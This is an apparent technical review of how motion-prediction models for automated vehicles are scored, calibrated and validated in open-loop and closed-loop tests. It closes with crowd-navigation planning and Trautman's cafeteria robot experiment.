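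Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, gets conditional predictions from a joint predictor by re-weighting its modes. Each mode includes a predicted path for the automated vehicle. If that path lies on average d metres from the plan under consideration, the mode's probability p becomes proportional to:

p × exp(−d / τ)

The constant τ sets how closely a mode has to match the plan to keep its weight. With τ at 4 metres, a mode 9 metres away keeps about 11% of its weight before rescaling, but with τ at 1 metre it keeps almost none. The engineer's choice of τ therefore affects how much other road users are predicted to adapt to the vehicle.

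Wang also tested whether the pairings matter by breaking the link between the vehicle's path and the traffic in 1,400 recorded scenes, without changing each road user's own probabilities. The scores for individual road users stayed the same, but the planner's choice changed in 3.0% of cases with the larger τ and 8.1% with the smaller one. It was unclear whether the choices got better or worse. Scores for individual road users therefore can't show whether a predictor gets right who gives way to whom.

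### How researchers score predictions

Researchers compare the predicted trajectories with what the road user went on to do. Let d(k,t) be the distance between the k-th predicted position and the recorded one at time t, and let T be the last moment predicted. The standard scores for one road user, which researchers then average over many, are:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ d(k,t)

minFDE = minₖ d(k,T)

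brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The first is the minimum average displacement error, which uses the predicted trajectory that stayed closest to the actual path overall. The second is the minimum final displacement error, which uses only the endpoint. In the third, *SHARP* (2026) describes p as the probability of the best-fitting trajectory, while *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines it as the highest probability assigned to any trajectory. Under the latter definition, a predictor that put 99% on the wrong future would avoid almost all of the penalty.

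The miss rate is the share of road users for whom every predicted endpoint was too far from the actual one. The Argoverse 2 benchmark sets the limit at 2 metres. According to *Motion Prediction*, Waymo's benchmark varies the limit with the road user's starting speed and how far ahead the prediction looks. For a car that starts at more than 11 m/s, a prediction eight seconds ahead can be off by up to 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways.

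A joint prediction must use the same mode for every road user. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* therefore averages the error over both road users before taking the minimum across modes, so a predictor can't combine its best guess for one road user with an incompatible guess for the other.

All these minimums are calculated in hindsight. A vehicle on the road can't identify in advance which of the six trajectories will turn out best. Predicting more trajectories can also lower the minimum but never raise it.

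Waymo ranks entries on its leaderboards by another score, soft mean average precision (soft mAP), which measures whether the trajectories given the highest confidence are the ones that come close to the path the road user actually took. Waymo calculates it separately for eight kinds of movement, such as left turns and U-turns, and averages the results, so rare movements count as much as driving straight. The score depends only on the order of the confidence values, so they needn't add up to 1, and halving all of them wouldn't change it.

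*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) shows that clustering several trajectories around the most likely endpoint helps lower minFDE, whereas spreading them out helps soft mAP and the miss rate. Researchers have therefore tuned predictors to whichever score a benchmark uses, and some have trained separate networks for different scores. The paper proposes training one network to estimate the whole range of possible futures, then choosing six trajectories to suit each score. This seems a better basis for validation, since a planner needs the probabilities of those futures more than six trajectories chosen to score well.

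### The main datasets and current results

Most published results come from two collections of recorded traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse 2. The figures below come from Yao and from the paper *Argoverse 2* by Wilson, Qi and colleagues.

| | Waymo Open Motion | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 576,000 (overlapping) | 250,000 |
| Total recording | 574 hours | 763 hours |
| Past given to the predictor | 1.1 seconds | 5 seconds |
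| Future to predict | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Roads covered | 1,750 km | 2,220 km |
| Cities | 6 | 6 |
| Types of road user scored | 3 | 5 |
| Traffic lights included | Yes | No |

All the cities are in the United States. Neither dataset is a fair sample of driving, because the researchers looked for difficult scenes. Wilson and colleagues scored each track for features such as unusual movement, a complicated road layout and crowded surroundings, then kept the highest-scoring tracks. This finds hard cases efficiently, but it also makes sudden turns more common in the data than on the road, so a predictor may learn probabilities for them that are too high for ordinary traffic.

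When Wilson and colleagues released Argoverse 2 in 2021, the best predictor they tried had a best-of-six endpoint error of 2.90 metres on vehicles, buses and motorcycles and a miss rate of 42%. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, compare more recent predictors on the benchmark's test scenes:

| Predictor | Endpoint error, best of six | Endpoint error, top guess | Miss rate | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
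| QCNet (2023) | 1.29 m | 4.30 m | 16% | 1.91 |
| DeMo (2024) | 1.17 m | 3.74 m | 13% | 1.84 |
| DONUT (2025) | 1.16 m | 4.06 m | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR (2026) | 1.17 m | 4.08 m | 13% | 1.83 |

DONUT and MoCAR predict each trajectory in segments of about a second, reprocessing the nearby lanes and road users after each segment. Even so, the best-of-six error has barely improved since 2024. The trajectory given the highest probability still has an error of about one car length.

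The score in the last column provides little evidence about the probabilities a planner would use. For DONUT, the probability penalty averages 1.79 − 1.16 = 0.63, which is what a predictor would get by giving the best-fitting trajectory a probability of about 21% every time. Giving all six trajectories equal probability would result in a penalty of 0.69. The penalty can be this high even if DONUT reliably tells a left turn from a right turn, because when several trajectories lie close together, the probability is split among them and it is partly luck which one ends up nearest.

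In July 2026, a version of DONUT that Knoche and colleagues trained with their proposed method had the best result on every metric in Waymo's single-agent benchmark. The original version had scored extremely poorly on soft mAP. Waymo's *Challenges* states that the company is holding no formal competitions in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open.

Predicting road users jointly is much harder than predicting each one separately. A faster version of ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 competition for pairs of interacting road users, with an endpoint error of 1.69 metres and a miss rate of 38%. Its single-agent counterpart missed about 12%, but the joint test is stricter because it counts a miss unless a single mode comes close enough for both road users. On the multi-agent version of Argoverse 2, *IMR* (2026) reports improving on the previous leader, QCNeXt, by 0.06 in the joint form of brier-minFDE.

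### When two predictors have the same error

In one version of the side-road example, the waiting car pulls out. Two predictors had each included this among their six trajectories, with an endpoint 1 metre from where the car ended up. The first gave that trajectory a probability of 60% and the second gave it 2%. Both predictors have a minFDE of 1 metre and neither counts as a miss, but a planner using the first would probably have slowed down, while one using the second would probably have held its speed.

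The brier-minFDE does separate the two predictors, at 1.16 for the first and 1.96 for the second. But its penalty for a low probability never exceeds 1, so a predictor can offset a poor probability with a precise endpoint. If the second predictor's endpoint had been only 20 centimetres out, it would also have scored 1.16, and its planner would have been no better prepared. The negative logarithm of the probability is a stricter measure. It is 0.51 for the first predictor and 3.91 for the second, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches zero.

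The first predictor isn't necessarily better, though. If drivers in this situation pull out one time in fifty, 2% was the correct probability, and the first predictor would make the vehicle slow down needlessly the other 49 times.

### Testing whether the probabilities are right

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. To test this, engineers collect many predictions, group them by probability, and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the predicted events happened. *Trajectory Prediction in Dynamic Object Tracking* (2025) gives the formula for the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by group size.

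For example, suppose a predictor gave drivers an average 5% chance of pulling out in 800 cases, and they did so in 7% of them. In another 200 cases it gave an average chance of 60%, and drivers pulled out in 45%. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the cases gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 percentage points.

Few researchers report such tests. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that calibration has received far less attention than other work on uncertainty. *AeroCast* (2026) observes that most studies assess probabilities only indirectly, by measuring the error of the best of several predictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated how well MoCAR's probabilities rank its predictions, but have not tested whether those probabilities are suitable for a planner.

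The average gap between predicted and actual risk can mislead. *CoSel* (2026) tested a predictor on 5,962 moments of driving in two simulated towns. For each moment, it tried 15 constant-speed paths and compared the predicted risk of a collision with how often the path hit a recorded road user. The average gap, or calibration error, was about 7 percentage points. In the middle of the range, the predictor was too cautious. When the vehicle also had data from roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 75% hit a road user 57% of the time. But when the vehicle relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit a road user. The recorded road users couldn't react, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic. Still, errors at zero are far more dangerous than errors at 75%, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

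Low probabilities are the hardest to check. If a predictor assigns an event a 2% probability in each of 1,000 cases and is exactly right, the event will happen about 20 times, but chance could easily make it 12 or 28. A test of that size can't distinguish 2% from 1.5%. To check a probability of one in 10,000 with the same relative precision, engineers would need about 200,000 comparable cases.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If 5% of waiting drivers pull out, a predictor that gives every driver a 5% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't identify the driver whose wheels have started to turn. A predictor can also be overconfident about cyclists and underconfident about cars, and the two errors can cancel out in the overall result. Engineers therefore have to test calibration separately for each type of road user and situation, which leaves fewer cases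 in each group.

Engineers can correct a predictor's probabilities after training it. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on software that predicts lane changes. One, isotonic regression, replaces each probability with the frequency observed for similar values, while keeping their order. The corrections reduced a calibration error that was already below 10%. They take little effort and are worth making, but they rely on new traffic resembling the traffic used to fit them, so a correction fitted to deliberately difficult scenes could be wrong on an ordinary street.

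### Where predictors do worst

Average scores mostly reflect routine driving. Xu and colleagues separately examined 3,007 cases in which the road user turned by at least 45 degrees. MoCAR missed 28% of these cases, compared with 12% of the other cases, and QCNet missed 36%, compared with 13%. Most of these turns were ordinary. Recordings contain far fewer drivers who reverse out of a junction, and fewer still who feint.

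*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors fall into two clusters, one low and one high. The high cluster accounted for between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the predictor and the dataset, so a safety case that gives only the average error would not show how often large errors occur.

Predictors can also struggle in unfamiliar cities. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit, and that pedestrians behave differently too. Researchers often test for this problem by training a predictor on one dataset and scoring it on another. When Xu and colleagues tested predictors trained on Argoverse 2 on the older Argoverse 1 without retraining, DeMo's best-of-six endpoint error rose from 1.17 to 2.03 metres, even though it was predicting three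 seconds ahead instead of six. MoCAR had the lowest error on Argoverse 1, at 1.24 metres.

However, *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* lists Miami and Pittsburgh as the sources of Argoverse 1, and both cities are also in Argoverse 2, so they were not new to the predictors. Much of the loss in performance probably came from the data, since the older recordings cover only the past two seconds and the researchers had to work out speed and heading from positions. If a change of format can reduce performance this much, a manufacturer should probably repeat its tests after changing a sensor, as well as before entering a new city.

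Predictors also have trouble with less common vehicles. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) reports a higher error for buses (1.51) than for all road users (1.32), measured by minADE with the probability penalty included. Argoverse 2 has a separate category for buses but not for fire engines, tractors or street sweepers, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how well a predictor handles those vehicles.

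A predictor can assign probabilities only to road users that have been detected. When *CoSel* added detections from roadside sensors, the share of paths rated risk-free that led to a collision fell from 7.1% to 2.9%. More than half of those unexpected collisions therefore seem to have happened because the vehicle's own sensors missed something. Better forecasts for the visible road users would not have prevented them. The vehicle would need another source of information, or an assumption about who might be hidden, for example behind a parked car.

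## Checking whether good predictions lead to safe driving

Prediction scores come from open-loop tests, in which recorded traffic continues the same way whatever the vehicle would have done. In a closed-loop test, usually a simulation, the planner drives the vehicle and its actions change what happens next. Open-loop tests are quick, inexpensive and exactly repeatable, but several studies since 2023 have found that a vehicle may drive no better, or even worse, with a predictor that scores better on them.

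### How a better score can fail to help

Displacement scores average prediction errors by their size in metres, regardless of how each error affects driving. For example, if a predictor places a cyclist one metre too far to the right, the planner may choose a path that should leave 1.5 metres of clearance but actually leaves half a metre. The same error about a car that is behind the vehicle and driving away raises the score by the same amount but has no effect on safety.

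Real drivers respond to what an automated vehicle does, but recorded traffic can't. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this difference the dynamics gap. A predictor affects how its own vehicle drives, which affects how other people drive, so two predictors tested on the same recorded traffic would face different traffic on the road.

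Small errors also accumulate. An open-loop test returns the vehicle to the human driver's path before each new prediction, which does not happen on the road. At 50 km/h, a vehicle whose heading is off by one degree is 24 centimetres out of place after one second and almost a metre after four. Its training data may contain few examples of driving from that position, so its next plan tends to be worse. Yadav and Meisen trained a network to predict the automated vehicle's path partly from positions it had reached through its own errors. Compared with ordinary training, this cut collisions by up to 27% on one dataset and 80% on another, which covers busy junctions.

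### When the planner ignores the mode that happens

A good forecast is no use if the planner ignores it. In the side-road example, suppose the predictor gives a 98% chance that the waiting car stays put and a 2% chance that it pulls out when the vehicle is 15 metres away. The planner ignores any outcome with a probability below 5%, so it holds 50 km/h, and then the car pulls out. The vehicle travels 7 metres before its brakes act, which leaves 8 metres for braking. Braking at 8 m/s², it hits the car at about 29 km/h.

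If the planner had slowed the vehicle to 40 km/h beforehand in response to the 2% chance, the vehicle would have needed 13.3 metres to stop and would have missed the car by 1.7 metres. Slowing down like this adds less than a second to the trip for each waiting car. The predictor's minFDE is the same in both cases.

With a 5% threshold, the planner can also ignore risks that together exceed 5%. If the vehicle passes ten waiting cars and each has a 2% chance of pulling out, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A predictor may also split one car's 6% chance of pulling out into three trajectories of 2% each, for turning left, turning right and going straight across. The planner would then ignore all three.

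However, discarding unlikely modes makes it easier to find a plan that passes a safety check. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, built a check that considers only the most probable mode of each road user. When they included every mode with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations in which no plan passed rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. Including modes with a probability as low as 2% would presumably raise that share further.

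### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Tran and colleagues tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator of crowded streets where other road users react to the vehicle. They ran each predictor with each planner on 50 short routes. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the vehicle came within a metre of another road user. The predictors' average error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with this score, but their average error during the simulated drives correlated strongly with it.

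They calculated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70% with the more sophisticated one. Counting only one predicted trajectory instead of several accounted for 70% of the simpler planner's mismatch by the same method, so the percentages do not add up to 100%. The dynamics gap was still the largest factor for both planners.

Computing time also affected the results. The simplest predictor, which assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, takes about a thousandth of a second. It scored 0.75 with the more sophisticated planner running in real time, compared with 0.62 for HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long. When the researchers slowed the simulation thirtyfold to give the planner more time, the simplest predictor scored 0.76 and HiVT scored 0.75. An open-loop benchmark would miss this effect because it doesn't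 penalise late predictions.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) studied planners instead of predictors. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road during 15 seconds of driving. All scores run from 0 to 100.

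| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. PDM-Closed, which extends it, assumes that all other road users keep their speed and direction, simulates 15 combinations of speed and lane position for four seconds each, and picks the best. If the best combination would still lead to a collision within two seconds, PDM-Closed brakes hard.

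Dauner and colleagues then added a learned component that adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84. The closed-loop scores stayed the same because the simulator's steering and speed control uses only the first two seconds of the path. An early version of this combination won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the three scores.

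These results don't show that simple rules are enough for real streets. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and it chooses between paths using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring. The traffic is also unrealistic, because replayed vehicles drive on as if the automated vehicle weren't there, while reactive ones keep to the middle of their lanes and are too passive. Even the human driver's path scored 80 among the reactive vehicles.

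Ordinary recordings also contain few near-collisions. To create some, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, took 14 recorded drives and used a neural network to redraw the camera images from new positions. They then put another vehicle on course to collide with the test vehicle in about four seconds. It might be stationary in the lane, oncoming, or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations. A planner scores 5 for avoiding the collision and otherwise:

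4 × (1 − v / r), or zero if this is negative

Here v is the impact speed and r is what it would have been if the planner had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

UniAD and VAD, two leading planners that turn camera images directly into a path, did badly on the test even though they detected the other vehicles accurately. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports that UniAD crashed in 67% of 2,000 runs, including 90% of those with an oncoming vehicle. Better detection would not have prevented many of these crashes. The test has no pedestrians because the image software can redraw only rigid objects.

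### Testing predictors and planners together

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors with two planners in 50 nuPlan scenes where the vehicle and another road user were on course to reach the same spot at nearly the same time. One planner uses only the most probable trajectory for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate responses to different possible trajectories. The study also included a "perfect" predictor that gave the planners the road users' recorded future movements.

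| Predictor | Endpoint error on nuPlan, best of six | Collisions, single-trajectory planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.23 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.23 m | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 1.43 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 1.43 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.46 m | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 2.49 m | 14% | 4% |

With perfect predictions, the single-trajectory planner still collided in six of the 50 scenes. Better prediction could not have prevented these collisions, which must have been caused by the planner or by replayed traffic that did not give way.

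The differences between predictors are less certain, because one collision changes the rate by two percentage points. MTR had four collisions (8%) and MTR-Mini had one (2%). That is too small a difference to conclude that smaller networks are safer, but the study also provides no evidence that predictions a few centimetres more accurate make a vehicle safer.

Bouzidi and colleagues also found that consistency between successive forecasts matters. In a benchmark, a model makes one forecast per scene, but in a vehicle it makes a new one many times a second. If the most probable trajectory keeps switching between "turns" and "goes straight", a planner that uses only that trajectory keeps revising its plan, and the vehicle drives jerkily. AutoBot's forecasts fluctuated far more than those of MTR or Wayformer, and its overall driving score with the single-trajectory planner was among the lowest.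 However, Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance, so the importance of consistency probably depends on the planner.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a better open-loop score can help. It compares planners' published results on open-loop benchmarks with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation with 220 routes. Across seven planners, displacement error did not predict the driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in its table give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value differs reliably from zero.

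The NAVSIM benchmark still replays recorded traffic, but it gives a planned path a score of zero if the path would cause a collision or leave the road. It also rewards progress and keeping a safe time gap. Across eight planners, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and most of the planners differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than planners that are nearly as good as each other.

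The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best collision score on NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. That may be only part of the explanation, because slow driving is reported separately under the Bench2Drive rules they used for this comparison. Under the other common set of rules, the score is multiplied by 0.70 for each slowness penalty and by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, so two slowness penalties lower the score more than one such collision. A planner with a higher closed-loop score is therefore not always safer.

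Theocharous and colleagues trained two planners on artificial near-collisions, each paired with an example of how to avoid the crash. They measured the planners' path errors on 20 such scenes kept out of training, and their collision rates on NeuroNCAP. They found mismatches between path error and collision rate in both directions.

| Planner | Path error at 3 seconds, before and after | Collisions, before and after |
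|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16.77 m → 1.99 m | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.97 m → 2.39 m | 52.7% → 28.2% |

UniAD learned to match the example paths but crashed almost as often as before, while SparseDrive moved further from the examples and crashed about half as often. One possible reason for this mismatch is that open-loop error counts any departure from the example as a mistake, even though there is usually more than one way to avoid a crash. The researchers kept the version of SparseDrive that did best in closed-loop driving, which may exaggerate its improvement but probably doesn't explain such a large one.

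### Why Waymo found the opposite

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with better open-loop results also drove better. The Waymo team trained 84 networks of the same design on 447,000 hours of driving. The largest had about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest. Open-loop error fell steadily as the team used more computing power for training.

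They then adapted networks from the series to drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other road users repeated recorded movements and others reacted. A run counted as a failure if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The team adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, so that none could look safer by driving timidly. The number of failures also fell as training computation increased.

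Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to earlier studies having compared different designs. One planner may have a lower displacement error than another but also use a different training objective, produce its path in a different way and react more slowly. Any of these differences can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Models within one family differ in little besides size and training, so the benefit of a better forecast is easier to see.

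Bouzidi and colleagues compared MTR and Wayformer with smaller versions, MTR-Mini and Wayformer-Mini, which drove about as well. This hardly contradicts Waymo, because each smaller version had the same endpoint error as its larger counterpart on the nuPlan recordings. The larger versions therefore had no open-loop advantage to carry over to driving.

Waymo's result is useful but narrower than it first appears. Two of its three kinds of failure measure how far the vehicle's progress differs from a human driver's. Open-loop error also measures departure from human driving, so we would expect the two to be related. The paper doesn't show separately how much collisions fell. A manufacturer can reasonably use open-loop scores to choose between versions of one system, but it can't assume that the scores will correctly rank that system against a different one, or that the relationship between open-loop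 error and failures will hold with a new planner.

### Ways of making better use of predictions

**Planning against several sampled futures.** *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates many possible futures for the scene and chooses a path that does acceptably across them by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose the vehicle would hit the waiting car at 29 km/h in two of 100 sampled futures and avoid it in the rest. The average impact speed over all 100 is only 0.6 km/h, which a planner might accept. Over the worst five it is 11.6 km/h, which a planner would be much less likely to accept.

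Meng and colleagues report better safety and comfort than earlier methods, but the approach needs many samples. If an event has a 2% probability, 20 samples will miss it two times out of three, and 100 samples will miss it 13% of the time. More samples take more computing time, and as Tran and colleagues found, a slow forecast can make driving worse. The method also considers only the ten nearest road users.

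A contingency planner makes several plans that start the same way and then branch. Near the side road, both plans might begin by slowing slightly. One then speeds up again if the car there stays put, and the other brakes if it moves. The vehicle doesn't have to decide what the car will do until it has seen more, but the shared part must leave enough room for the braking plan to work. At 50 km/h, braking must begin at least 19 metres from the side road, and at 40 km/h, at least about 13.

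In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests with learned predictors, contingency planning reduced the collision rate from 10–16% to 2–8%, but the vehicle drove 6–16% more slowly and less smoothly. Some of the safety benefit seems to come from how the planner searches for a safe path, rather than from preparing for several futures. When predictions were perfect and there was only one future to prepare for, it still had only one collision, compared with six for the other planner. Yadav and Meisen warn that contingency planning can make a vehicle too cautious in complicated traffic.

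Engineers can weight prediction errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan. They run the planner twice, once with the predicted movements and once with the real ones, and measure how much the plan changes. An error about a cyclist ahead then counts for a lot, and one about a car driving away counts for almost nothing. This test is easy to run because it needs only recordings, but the recorded traffic can't react to the vehicle. The score also applies to only one planner, so engineers must recalculate it if the planner changes. When Tran and colleagues counted only the road users who might affect the vehicle's plan, the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance shrank by 17% with one planner and 12% with the other.

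Hu and colleagues left an existing planner, VAD, unchanged and added an independent safety check that adjusts the planner's path. The check generates several candidate paths, rejects any that would come too close to another road user's predicted position, and selects the best of the rest. If none remains, the vehicle follows the middle of the route. A separate control can brake in either case. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The vehicle also completed an average of 72% of each route, up from 56%, so collisions per kilometre probably fell by about a third.

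However, the check uses forecasts from the planner it is checking. If VAD doesn't predict that a car will pull out, the check won't account for it either. A monitor based on assumed limits, such as RSS, doesn't have this weakness, but it has to allow for unlikely behaviour and so intervenes more often.

### What a validator should ask for

A prediction score alone should not count as evidence that a vehicle is safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts, which is a sensible minimum. The manufacturer should run the closed-loop test with the predictor and planner it intends to release, on the vehicle's own computer, so that slow forecasts arrive late in the test as they would on the road. It should repeat the test whenever the predictor or planner changes.

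A validator should also ask for a simulation run in which the planner receives perfect predictions. If the vehicle still crashes, the manufacturer needs to fix the planner or the simulated traffic before it spends more on prediction. The validator should also find scenes where the predictor gave a dangerous mode a low probability, and make that mode happen. The manufacturer should state which modes its planner ignores and their total probability across all road users in the scene.

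Test results should report the collision rate separately from progress and comfort, along with the number of scenes tested. A planner that completes 50 scenes without a collision could still have a true collision rate of almost 6% in scenes of that kind. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 scenes without a collision.

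## Planning among people who react to the vehicle

Even with good forecasts, a vehicle can get stuck if its planner treats other people's movements as fixed, because the plan leaves out the room people would make for it. Researchers studied this problem first with small robots in crowds of pedestrians and later with cars. Their solution is to plan on the assumption that people will cooperate, which is dangerous when someone doesn't.

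### The freezing robot problem

Early robots predicted where each person nearby would go, then looked for a path that avoided them all. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) finds this "predict-then-act" approach in nearly every study before 2010. It works when few people are around. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) study the "freezing robot" problem that occurs in denser crowds, where the planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

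Suppose two pedestrians are walking towards a robot, 3 metres apart, and the robot needs a gap of 1 metre to pass between them. The standard deviation of each pedestrian's predicted sideways position is 0.2 metres now and grows by 0.3 metres each second. If the planner keeps two standard deviations clear of each pedestrian, the usable gap is 3 metres minus four standard deviations.

| Seconds ahead | Usable gap | Usable gap if the initial uncertainty is zero |
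|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.5 | 1.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| 1.5 | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 2 | None | 0.6 m |

The gap becomes too narrow after 1 second. Perfect sensors, which would remove the initial uncertainty, delay this only until about 1.7 seconds. If the pedestrians are 3 seconds away, the planner finds no way between them with or without perfect sensors.

Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction doesn't remove the problem, although the gap would stay open longer if the uncertainty grew more slowly. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why. Even if the planner had everyone's exact future path, it would still have to fit the robot into whatever space those paths left free. Each extra person takes up some of that space, so the best remaining path, judged by its length and any near-collisions, can only stay the same or get worse. In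 a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty reduces the free space further because the planner has to allow for each person being anywhere within a larger area.

The argument applies only to individual forecasts, which predict what people would do if the robot weren't there. Three friends walking abreast with 80 centimetres between them leave no room for a robot that needs a metre, even if the planner knows their paths exactly. But they would probably step aside for another walker, and may for a robot. Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts help in sparser crowds. Roads are rarely as crowded as a busy dining hall, but a full motorway lane presents the same difficulty, because every gap may be too short until a driver makes room.

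Another approach is to keep the robot away from places where it would freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot stuck and steers it around that zone. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in difficult indoor scenes. But this approach needs free space to steer into, which a car at the end of a slip road doesn't have.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

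Trautman and Krause's remedy was to make one forecast for the robot and the people together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), starts with a separate forecast for each person. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths, which the researchers fit to recordings of people walking. The robot has one too, which takes account of its destination. IGP multiplies all these forecasts together, along with a term ψ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

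p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

ψ is the product, over every pair and every moment, of 1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

d is the distance between the pair at that moment, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. Trautman chose α between 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two people would be in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Colliding paths therefore get almost no probability, while paths on which two walkers part slightly to let the robot through remain quite likely. About ten times a second, the planner searches for the most probable set of paths and the robot takes the first step of its own path.

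Trautman considered predicting people's paths conditional on the robot's path, but rejected the idea because the model would assume that everyone gives way to whatever the robot does. He expected this to produce an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. IGP gives neither side priority. If someone doesn't make room, new observations eventually outweigh the initial assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

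Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argue in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that because researchers write the avoidance term by hand, the robot's paths may not resemble human ones. They instead learned from recordings how a person's velocity depends on the number of other people in each cell of a grid around that person. This improved predictions further into the future, but they didn't test the method on a robot.

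### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman tested IGP at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A robot with a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the diners. Trautman followed the robot. If it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision looked imminent, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

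The experiment had 488 runs. In 85 of them people drove the robot by remote control, and in 80 it used a reactive planner, which only adjusted its speed along a straight line. The other three planners compare as follows:

| Planner | Individual forecasts | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Several possible destinations | 126 | 63% |
| IGP | One destination | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal IGP | Several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

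IGP did better than the noncooperative planner despite using cruder individual forecasts, which is the experiment's best evidence that modelling cooperation matters more than refining the forecast for each person. The noncooperative planner often sent the robot creeping along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. Only the reactive planner froze, waiting for the crowd to thin, and it effectively made no progress at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

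The threefold difference between the best and worst planners is partly due to the crowds they met. In Trautman's counts, the noncooperative planner did a larger share of its runs in dense crowds. If multi-goal IGP had faced the same mix of densities and kept its own failure rate at each, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs instead of 19%. Basic IGP would have been unsafe in about 42% instead of 28%. IGP would still have a clear advantage, but the multi-goal version would be unsafe about half as often as the noncooperative planner, rather than a third as often.

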